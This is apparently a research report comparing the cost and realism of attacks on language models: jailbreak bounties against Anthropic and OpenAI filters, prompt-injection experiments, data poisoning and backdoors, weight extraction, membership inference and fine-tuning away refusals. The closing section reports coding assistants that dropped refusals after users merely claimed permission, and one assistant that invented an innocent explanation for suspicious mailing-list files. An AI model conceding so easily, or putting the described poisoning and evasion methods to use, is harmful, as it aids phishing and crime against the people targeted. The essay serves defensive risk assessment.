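The 12 defences also don't cover every design. Nasr and colleagues left out assistants that commit to a plan before reading outside content, because the attack would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These assistants can do fewer kinds of task, but extra queries don't help an attacker much against them.

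### How the contestants did

The contest had 40 challenges. Contestants typed hidden instructions into a box, watched the assistant work and tried again. The overall winner received $8,000, and whoever found the shortest successful text for each challenge received $200.

Human contestants and the automated rewriting attack both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. However, this compares many people with one run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored lower than the program. One good contestant was therefore roughly as effective as the program, and the perfect human score depended on having many people with different ideas.

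Most individual submissions failed. In one challenge with GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, 2.3% of submissions worked without MELON and 1.1% worked with it. These rates probably understate what a serious attacker could do, since contestants who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions to win the $200.

### Thousands of hours against Claude

Anthropic has published the most detailed records of human attackers' effort. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters that read both a user's messages and the model's answers and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their bounty programme offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten test questions.

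Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. These participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per hour of attack, which is low for skilled security work. At an assumed $100 per hour, the same labour would have cost $472,000.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, the most successful participant answered a total of six questions across all their reports.

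Sharma and colleagues argue that a 60% success rate is less dangerous than it may sound, because making a weapon takes many steps. An attacker who needed ten detailed answers in a row, with a 60% chance of getting each, would get all of them about 0.6% of the time. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker has no other source of information. Someone who can fill the gaps from a textbook or a less protected model would succeed more often.

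The prototype was also too strict to sell, since it would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. Even so, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software error that let some text through after the filter had triggered. An attacker who finds such an error doesn't have to beat the filter. Many of the other high-scoring reports exploited the automatic grading, for instance with very long answers, so their scores probably overstate how much useful help they contained.

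In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on four later systems, with eight questions and top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer at least six questions in half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Prompts sent | High-risk jailbreaks | Prompts per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
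| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Cheap filter first, better filter if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| Version for commercial use | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

The last system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and its filters use 3.5% as much computing power as those of the first system. Anthropic seems to have made attacks harder while reducing the computing power its defenses need, which is unusual in security.

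However, the evidence for the last step is weak. If the commercial version were no better than the first system, 198,000 prompts should have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, but one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time, assuming discoveries are independent. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the reward rules and half of the questions before testing the last two systems.

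The person who broke the commercial version reported spending 30 hours on it, but participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total. At $100 per hour, that is $3,000 for the person who succeeded and $173,600 for the whole group. The lower figure applies to an attacker who already knows they are as skilled as that person, while an organisation that has to hire people without knowing who will succeed should expect to pay closer to the higher one.

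Attackers who get past a filter may also get less accurate answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions disguised in two ways that had got past the older filters. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other, a relative loss, or "jailbreak tax", of 34% and 56%. Each question has four answer choices, so 32.3% is only a little better than guessing. The tax may be shrinking for jailbreaks that only have to get past a model's training, but a filter that forces the attacker to disguise both the question and the answer could keep it high.

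### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests by a government team that attacks models with their developers' cooperation. The team found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The report compares two systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, roughly 40 times as long.

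Part of this increase arose because the expert had to develop a new jailbreak for the second system, but broke the first with one that was already public. Later attackers could reuse the new jailbreak until the developer fixed the weakness.

The comparison covers only two systems, and the UK AI Security Institute found that progress elsewhere was uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, and the same model could be much easier to break on subjects other than biology. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In a public attack contest, general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

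Relying on a single kind of test can give a misleading picture of cybersecurity safeguards. The Decoder reported that the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 states that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

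The experts who spent these hours had unusual access. When the institute tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off some enforcement. An outsider with equal skill would presumably take longer, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer still.

### What a prize measures

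A bounty looks like a market price for a jailbreak. OpenAI has run several for biological risks, starting with the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for users, followed by the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into a permanent private programme and doubled the top prize.

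| Programme | Task | Top prize |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first filters | Ten questions | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, later filters | Eight questions | $25,000 to $35,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Ten questions with one prompt | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 at first | Five questions with one prompt | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 from July 2026 | A set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

The amounts aren't directly comparable, because the questions and rules differ. A higher prize also doesn't prove that a model is harder to break. A company might raise its prize because nobody has claimed it, or because it has become more worried about what a jailbreak could do.

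When nobody claims a prize, it is tempting to conclude that a jailbreak costs more than the prize. But each contestant has to allow for the chance of losing. If R is the prize, q is the contestant's chance of winning it and w is the value they put on an hour of their time, it is worth spending at most

$$h = \frac{qR}{w}$$

hours on the attempt. Suppose ten equally good people compete for $25,000, only the first to succeed gets paid, and each values their time at $100 per hour. Even if one of them is sure to win, each has a 10% chance and should stop after 25 hours. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone will succeed, each should stop after 12.5 hours. An unclaimed prize would then show that none of the ten broke the model with about $1,250 to $2,500 worth of work. A lone attacker who is confident of success and values the result at $25,000 could afford 250 hours.

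A claimed prize is more informative. The winner thought the attempt was worthwhile, so the work probably cost them less than the prize plus the value they place on reputation or enjoyment. That total is an upper bound on the cost for somebody with the winner's skill and permission to attack, and it no longer applies once the developer fixes the weakness.

Several features of bounties make models look harder to break than they are. Anthropic chose participants partly for their ethical judgement, and OpenAI requires applicants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the people a defender most fears are unlikely to take part. Anyone who could use a jailbreak repeatedly, or sell it, may prefer not to submit it. The rules can also require more than an attacker needs. For GPT-5, OpenAI paid $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team that did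 it with several prompts, although several prompts would serve an attacker who wants the answers just as well.

Participants in Anthropic's bounty sent 569,000 prompts to the third system in its table of later tests, and nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer every question. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools.

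Other features make attacks easier for contestants than for criminals. Contestants have permission, so they don't risk prosecution. Anthropic gave participants in its later tests sample questions, the marking criteria and free use of the model. In the earlier programme, Sharma and colleagues described the filters to participants, told them which answers had passed, and then let them try again, whereas a novice who wants to make a weapon usually can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

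Sharing knowledge could help or hurt attackers. Secrecy rules keep bounty hunters from building on one another's work, while people on a criminal forum can improve a jailbreak together. But developers can read forums too, and a jailbreak that thousands of people use is easier to notice than one that a single person keeps secret.

### Getting caught

Contestants with permission to attack don't have to replace banned accounts. For a real attacker, replacing them could easily cost more than computing or labour, particularly if they use an automated search that sends thousands of suspicious prompts.

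The commercial version of Anthropic's filters took 198,000 prompts to break once. Cunningham and colleagues counted only prompts from users whose messages the filters blocked more than 5% of the time, so the filters must have blocked at least 9,900 of them. If Anthropic closed an account after 50 blocked prompts, the attack would have used up at least 198 accounts, or 3,960 if the filters had blocked every prompt. OpenAI accepts the same person's documents for an identity check only once every 90 days. Under that limit, verifying 198 accounts would take about 50 people's documents and a year.

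A single skilled person would need far fewer accounts. Participants averaged about 114 prompts per hour, so 30 hours of work is roughly 3,400 prompts. At a 5% block rate, 171 of those would be blocked, which would use up four accounts. If every prompt were blocked, the person would need 69. Bans are therefore most effective against attackers who make up for a lack of skill with many attempts. The limit of 50 blocked prompts per account is hypothetical, and a company that sets its limit too low will ban legitimate users such as chemists and novelists.

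A provider can also make an attacker's work harder without closing their account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. An attacker using a flagged account may therefore misjudge which attacks would work from a new one.

This expense disappears when attackers run the model on their own computers, because nobody is monitoring them. It is also small for somebody who buys or copies a finished jailbreak and sends it only a few times. Detection mainly raises the cost of discovering attacks, so its protection depends on how quickly new attacks spread and how quickly developers fix the weaknesses they exploit.

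### Whether expertise stays scarce

Most of the human figures describe people with rare skills, so they are useful measures of attacker cost only while those skills stay rare. Developers have begun to automate the work. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI unveils GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against attacks*, describes a model that OpenAI built to find weaknesses in its other systems. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injection, and tested GPT-6 Astra with its latest automated attackers.

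OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That is about 80 years of computing on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. At an assumed $1 per hour, it would cost about $700,000, far more than a hobbyist could afford.

An attacker with the same budget would still be worse off than OpenAI. The company can search its own model for weaknesses without getting banned and can fix what it finds before anyone else has access. An outsider has to use a monitored service or practise on a different model and hope the results carry over. But the outsider needs only one weakness that the company missed. According to Penligent, human testers were still finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its launch, so the automated search evidently hadn't made them redundant.

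Outsiders don't have GPT-Red, but they can use other capable models. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, a commercial model from 2025 did better than two of the three people who attempted every shared scenario. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that models with downloadable weights were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and anyone who downloads them can train them for any purpose. If skill at attacking models improves along with general ability, the expertise in these studies will get cheaper quite quickly. The best-defended models may be an exception for a while, because their developers can use the same improvements first.

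If expertise were easier to get, more people could attack a model, but red teams and bounties can't measure how many of them would want to. Suppose one customer in 1,000 could break a model within 30 hours, and one in 100,000 wants help with a biological weapon. If the two traits are unrelated, one customer in 100 million has both. If automation lets one customer in ten break the model, that fraction rises to one in a million. These fractions are invented, and the traits could well be related, since a person who badly wants a weapon may work harder to learn how to get past the safeguards. Contests with paid, vetted volunteers can improve the estimate of how many people are able to attack, but researchers have to estimate how many want to from what people do without being invited.

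## Experiments on attacks that need more than a chat prompt

Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot, so jailbreak experiments mostly have to measure effort. Other attacks depend more on access. An attacker who wants to corrupt a model's training data first has to add material to it, and one who hides instructions in an email has to guess what the assistant will be doing when it reads them. Researchers often assume this access in a sentence or two and then measure how well the attack works. Later experiments have tested several of these assumptions, and some turned out to be far easier to meet than critics expected.

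### Hidden instructions

Studies of indirect prompt injection differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) simulates a banking assistant and assumes that the attacker knows how the system retrieves content, while acknowledging that this is not typical of commercial systems. In *TopicAttack* (2025), the attacker knows the harmless text around the hidden instruction, but not the model, its instructions or the user's request. This assumption is modest because the attacker has often written that text too. The attacker in *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) knows the task and learns from the agent's responses, but can't see inside the model. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, considers both an attacker who doesn't know the user's task and one who knows the whole system and sees the defence's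 feedback.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) measured how much it helps an attacker to know the user's task. It tested 80 combinations of an ordinary task and a malicious goal in simulated office, banking, travel and chat software. In one version, the attacker prepared a hidden instruction for a single known task. In the other, the attacker didn't know what the user would ask for and used 18 sample combinations to prepare a reusable instruction. Both versions used a second language model to write and revise the instructions. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

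| Attacker's knowledge | Model that wrote the attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact task | GPT-5 | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| Sample tasks only | GPT-5 | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| Exact task | GPT-5 Mini | 36.6% | 2.8% |
| Sample tasks only | GPT-5 Mini | 10.7% | 0.4% |

When GPT-5 wrote the attacks, an attacker who didn't know the task did as well as one who did. With GPT-5 Mini, not knowing the task cut success by 71% against Qwen3-4B and 86% against GPT-5. An attacker could therefore make up for missing knowledge by paying for a better model, which gets easier as capable models get cheaper.

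A reusable instruction took about 2.4 hours to prepare on an H200, a data-centre GPU, compared with 0.6 hours for an instruction tailored to one task, so it is cheaper for an attacker who expects more than four different tasks. At an assumed $3 per hour, the GPU time for the reusable instruction costs about $7. The attacker must also pay for the second model.

None of the sample tasks came from the travel software, where the reusable instructions never worked on GPT-5 but still worked on Qwen3-4B. To succeed against the stronger model, the attacker apparently had to know what kind of assistant they were attacking. Hofer and colleagues also gave every attacker full knowledge of the agent's tools and prompt format, so the experiment doesn't show how well an outsider would do against a company's private system.

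Access to a model's weights helped attackers less than knowing how the model was used. Gradient attacks succeeded on about 24% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, roughly half the rate of attacks written by a language model. On two of the four kinds of software, the attacks did at least as well when Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradients with random guesses. Gradient attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reusable gradient attack also took 21.9 GPU-hours to prepare, about nine times as long as the method that didn't need the weights.

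All these rates apply to agents that have already read the hidden instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) makes this condition explicit. Its attacker is an ordinary participant, such as a seller or a contributor to a software project, who can write only where that role allows and doesn't know the user's task. The attacker tries to distort a decision that the agent might plausibly make after reading the planted text, and the benchmark measures success only in runs that reach that decision. The chance that a planted text does harm in any given run is therefore

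$$P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{decision arises} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{attack works} \mid \text{both})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant reads the attacker's text in 2% of its runs, that a quarter of those runs involve the relevant decision, and that the attack then works 40% of the time. The attack would succeed in one run in 500. That may be enough for a criminal who can reach a million assistants, but it is too low for someone with one particular victim. A dishonest seller has better odds than either, because a shopping agent has to read the seller's listing and decide whether to buy.

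### Buying a place in the training data

Data poisoning looked impractical for years because researchers expressed the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data. In most of the papers that Grosse and colleagues examined, the attacker changed at least 10% of it. Work on language models used smaller shares. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme, describes an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of a model's initial training data had effects that survived later training for three of four attack goals, all except jailbreaking. But 0.1% of a large dataset is still a lot of text. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, so the attacker would have to supply 260 million.

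Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated the cost of tampering with training data in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They studied ten image datasets, most with captions, that developers distribute as lists of web addresses. Some of the domains on these lists had lapsed, so anyone could buy them and change the images. An attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for no more than $60 a year. For one dataset of 747 million images, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% on the day it was released.

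To check whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each, counted the requests, and returned only error messages. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 images in a dataset of about 400 million, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time.

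They found no sign that anyone had used the attack. After they reported it, the maintainers of six datasets added checks that a downloaded file matches the original. Three datasets that other developers released later had no such check, so this known, inexpensive fix didn't become standard.

Carlini and colleagues also described a way to poison text from Wikipedia that takes good timing instead of money. Moderators usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, so an edit made shortly before a snapshot can stay in the training data after moderators remove it from the live page.

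The share of the training data that an attacker needs to poison fell much further in 2025. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tried to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

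For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Under the older assumption of 0.1%, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length, roughly 600 times as many. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples again largely determined success, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

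### Getting past the filters

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker has to put them on the web and hope that a crawler collects them and that the developer's filters let them through. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on other people's websites:

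$$P(\text{included}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The first number is the share of crawled pages that had comments, the second is the chance that a comment remained after text extraction, and the third is the chance that the page then passed quality filters. At this rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the dataset has to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and consider this feasible for someone with automated commenting software.

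About 97% of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who skips them would need to post only about 6,300 comments. But the comments in this study averaged under 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect as 250 long documents. Graf and colleagues also simulated the comments instead of posting them, so their estimate leaves out moderators, spam filters and account checks. Advertisements did not work at all because their content didn't appear in the text that crawlers saved.

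A developer could add filters that look for poison. *TARE* (2026) argues that this only multiplies the attacker's work by a constant. If a filter removes a share p of the poisoned documents, the attacker submits

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

times as many. A filter that catches 90% raises the requirement from 250 documents to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. *TARE* doesn't regard either number as a barrier, on the grounds that an extra document costs almost nothing.

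The cost of placing 25,000 documents depends on how the attacker does it. At a tenth of a cent each, they cost $25. If each one needs a new account and a person to get past the sign-up checks, at perhaps $1 each, they cost $25,000. A larger number of documents also gives moderators more chances to notice a pattern. A constant-factor increase in cost can be enough to deter an attacker with a limited budget, as with the email campaign in the economic example.

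Current filters may also catch less than 90%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that opponents of AI use to interfere with training. One service produces code with deliberate mistakes. The researchers found defects in 66.5% of its samples, but a public filtering process accepted 93.6% of them, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters check the form of the code, not whether it is correct. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, already held 564 documents from these kinds of tools, and one page had got into a published training dataset. The tools' output can evidently reach training data, though the tools don't plant triggers and Zhang and colleagues didn't show that they had changed any model's behaviour.

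### From poisoned documents to a useful backdoor

Developers train a model further before they release it, which may remove the effect of the poison, though the evidence is mixed. Graf and colleagues tried to make models prefer one company to another. Poisoning 0.1% of the training text shifted the preferences of a model with 1.3 billion parameters by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after the model was trained to follow instructions. Smaller models kept more of the effect. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 examples, or 2% of those that taught a model to refuse, was enough for the trigger to work more than 90% of the time. Further training on clean examples of preferred answers stopped the trigger from working.

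Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They wanted an agent to run an attacker's command on the user's computer, which would be far more useful to a criminal than gibberish. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text, then turned the models into agents using only clean data. The table gives results for the largest model. An attack succeeds if the agent produces the command at least once in 32 attempts.

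| Poisoned share | Approximate documents | Trigger | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | A folder name that occurs naturally on the target's computer | 92.7% |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | A rare string that the attacker has to plant | 10.5% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | The same rare string | 1.4% |

Preference training hardly weakened the natural trigger. Larger models were more vulnerable to it, and the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. The style of the attacker's documents also made a large difference. Another style, with the same trigger and the same amount of poison, worked only 3.2% of the time. Whether a backdoor survives therefore seems to depend on how it is planted and what it does, so a result for one backdoor doesn't show whether others would survive.

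The amount of text needed for a useful backdoor is much less certain than "250 documents" suggests. The 2,500 documents in the last row contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents. About that much text reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' study, but in the other study it produced a harmful command on only 1.4% of prompts, and only one training run was done. The 92.7% result took 200 times as much text, or 500,000 documents. If comments survived at the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker relying on them would need nearly 13 million to plant that many documents.

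Hu and colleagues didn't try the natural trigger with less poison, so the attack might need far fewer documents than they used. If the trend with size continues, a frontier model might also be easier to poison than their 4-billion-parameter one. But the attacker has to wait for a developer to collect the data, train a model and sell it, with no way to check progress. A criminal who needs an income would probably choose something quicker, while a state could wait. The developer also gets another chance to stop the attack, by running the agent in a restricted environment or making it ask a person before it executes a risky command.

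Fine-tuning datasets are smaller than pretraining datasets and may be easier targets. *PoisonForge* (2026) assumes that the attacker can plant about ten poisoned examples among 1,000 in a dataset that a company downloads from a public site without checking it. An attacker can also publish a model that already contains a backdoor. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 48.1% of practitioners fine-tuned models from third parties, so many companies could be exposed. Preparing poisoned examples needn't cost much. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) used about 76 GPU-hours to choose effective ones for an attack on a fine-tuning service, which comes to $228 at $3 per GPU-hour.

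### What an API can give away

A customer who pays for a model's answers can sometimes work out part of the model itself. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The final layer turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for each token that could come next:

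$$z = W\,g(p)$$

Here g(p) is the list of h internal numbers that the model computes for a prompt p, W is the final layer, and z is the list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but h is usually a few thousand, so the scores can vary in only h independent directions, however many prompts the attacker tries. The attacker can count these directions to find h, then use standard linear algebra to recover W, up to a change of coordinates that can't be determined from the outputs.

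The same method recovered h for GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the model's whole final layer would cost less than $2,000, but they didn't do it.

The attack relied on two API features, both of which had legitimate uses. Customers could see the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and they could raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The low price therefore applied to the APIs as they were before those changes.

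The attacker also got fairly little for the money. The value of h gives a clue to a model's size, which a rival might like to know, but nobody can run a model from its final layer alone. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists other isolated components that researchers had extracted by then, such as the rule a model uses to choose its next token.

A rival who wants a working product would do better to copy the model's behaviour by training on its answers. Studies of this kind of copying give little detail about the attacker. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer et al., 2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction stated a threat model explicitly, and that some of those ran experiments that didn't match it. The papers also differed on whether the attacker had data like the original training data, data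 from another subject or no real data.

The assumptions behind distillation are easy to meet for a language model. Anyone can write prompts or take them from public text, and the provider wants to sell answers in bulk. Distillation is therefore much more realistic than extracting the exact weights, and it doesn't depend on an unusual API feature that the provider can remove without losing many customers.

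### Working out what a model trained on

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data, so the attacker must already have the text. An author could use it to check whether a company trained on her novel, but it wouldn't help a thief discover a stranger's medical history.

Some methods also require reference models, which the attacker trains with and without known texts to learn how the outputs differ. Graf and colleagues' largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, took about nine hours to train on four H100 machines. If each machine has eight GPUs, that is 288 GPU-hours, or $864 at $3 per hour, and fifty reference models of this size would cost about $43,000. A model with 100 times as many parameters, trained on 100 times as much text, would need 10,000 times as much computing. Each reference model would then cost more than $8 million, and only a large developer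 could pay for 50.

A developer can therefore use a strong result with many reference models to estimate how much its model might reveal, but that doesn't mean an outsider could learn the same thing. If the API shows token probabilities, outsiders can use simpler tests, such as measuring how confidently the model predicts each word. Grosse and colleagues found that 37.3% of practitioners' systems let outsiders send inputs and see outputs, the basic access that membership inference needs. In some of these cases the training data was public, so the attack would have been pointless.

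Training-data extraction doesn't require the attacker to have the text in advance, but they may need it to check what they get. If a model produces a name and a telephone number, the attacker can't easily tell whether the model memorised them or made them up. Researchers can compare the output with copies on the public web, but this can only confirm text that was already public. A criminal after private records has no such copy and would have to call the number. Testing the output might be worthwhile for a password or an access key, which takes seconds to try, but much less so for an ordinary sentence from somebody's email.

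### Training away refusals

An attacker who has a model's weights can train away its refusals instead of looking for a jailbreak. A rough upper estimate of the cost comes from the size of a typical fine-tuning run. Training takes about

$$6NT$$

Training takes about 6NT FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens in the training examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* used 24,500 examples and models with up to 8 billion parameters. At about 170 tokens per example, roughly the average in *PoisonForge*, the examples contain 4.2 million tokens, and training the largest model takes about 200,000 trillion FLOP. On GPUs running at a thirtieth of an L40S's rated speed, as in the jailbreak experiments, this would take under five GPU-hours and cost less than $5 at the earlier assumed price of $1 per hour.

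The true cost may well be lower, since training usually makes better use of a GPU than this estimate assumes and the attacker probably needs fewer examples. Running the same training on a model with 100 times as many active parameters would cost about $500. Only the first attacker needs to know how to run the training, because they can publish the altered model for everyone else.

Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive such training, and they can report how many training steps a safeguard withstands. This is more informative than "tamper-resistant" because it specifies the attacker's budget, but even a large number of steps can be inexpensive. Suppose a safeguard on an 8-billion-parameter model survives 10,000 steps, each using 32 examples of 170 tokens. By the same calculation, those steps would cost an attacker about $61, which is 13 times the cost of the run above but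 still within a hobbyist's budget. The attacker may also choose different data or settings, and a safeguard that survives 10,000 steps of one kind of training may not survive 10,000 steps of another.

Who controls the training matters at least as much. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists what the defender must control for each defence to work. Some defences require control of the prompt format, and others require control of the training. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service controls both and can also inspect customers' data. Publishing the weights gives up both kinds of control, because whoever downloads the model chooses the prompt format and the training.

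Hosted fine-tuning has also been vulnerable. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Once OpenAI closes that service, attackers who relied on it will have to find another provider or use an open model.

### The assumptions side by side

The table gives rough costs and the attackers most likely to meet each set of assumptions. Figures marked "est." are calculated from the studies' numbers. GPU time is priced at $3 per hour, except where the text above uses $1.

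| Attack | Access assumed | Cost | Plausible attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable hidden instruction (Hofer and colleagues) | Text that the agent reads, knowledge of its tools and typical tasks | 2.4 GPU-hours plus model fees | Criminals, dishonest sellers |
| Gradient attack carried over to a closed model (Hofer and colleagues) | Weights of another model, knowledge of the agent's tools | 21.9 GPU-hours, with under 2% success on three of four closed models | Hardly anyone |
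| Control of 0.01% of an image dataset (Carlini and colleagues) | Lapsed domains on the dataset's list | Up to $60 a year | Hobbyists, ideological groups |
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents in the training data | About 6,300 comments (est.), if short comments suffice | Ideological groups |
| Harmful command from an agent (Hu and colleagues) | About 500,000 documents in the training data | Nearly 13 million comments (est.) | States |
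| Final layer of a commercial model (Carlini and colleagues) | Token probabilities and adjustable scores | $20 to $2,000, before the APIs changed | Researchers, rivals |
| Membership inference with 50 reference models | A candidate text, similar training data | $43,000 for small models (est.) | Developers testing their own models |
| Removal of refusals | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | Under $5 for a small open model (est.) | Almost anyone with basic skills |

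The labels "white-box" and "black-box" are a poor guide to which of these attacks are realistic. Removing refusals and transferring a gradient attack to a closed model both require access to a model's weights. Removing refusals is among the cheapest attacks in the table, while the gradient attack costs more than the black-box alternative and seldom works. A reviewer who rejected every white-box attack as unrealistic would be right about the gradient attack but badly wrong about removing refusals.

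Poisoning shows why each objection to an attack should be judged separately. Critics doubted that anyone could control enough of the training data, and that objection is now weak for simple backdoors. It is still reasonable to doubt that the effects of poisoning would survive later training or be useful to the attacker.

How long an attack stays cheap also depends on whether the developer controls what it relies on. OpenAI and Google could change their APIs to end a cheap attack on their models soon after they learned of it, but no developer can remove comment sections from the web or recall weights that people have downloaded. The cost of an attack that relies on something outside the developer's control is more likely to fall as attackers' methods improve. A developer who has dismissed such an attack as too expensive should check the figure again before training the next model.

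## What attackers have been observed doing

An attack that researchers can run for a few dollars may go unused if criminals have an easier way to make money. Records of real attacks show which methods attackers choose. For language models, most of these records come from AI providers, who can read their customers' prompts, and from security companies that investigate break-ins, but one collection comes from the attackers' own computers.

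### Attackers' prompt logs

AI coding assistants keep logs of what their users type. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence team of the networking company Cisco, published a study of logs from attackers who used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The logs include refusals and failed attempts, so they are better evidence of effort than a list of successful attacks. But the study covers individual cases, so it shows how some attackers work but not how many there are.

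The attackers mostly used the assistants to write malicious software, run criminal operations on a larger scale and look for vulnerabilities. They usually got past refusals with a sentence or two. They claimed to own the system they were targeting, or said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty. Some split the work into pieces that each looked harmless, and some saved a general statement of permission in the assistant's memory so they wouldn't have to repeat it. Cisco Talos found no sophisticated encoding or evasion techniques.

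In one case, the operator of a bulk-email business wanted to send "account updates" to tens of millions of people. The assistant first called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator replied that the recipients were former users of his site, and the assistant dropped its objection without checking this. It also made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses had come from other companies.

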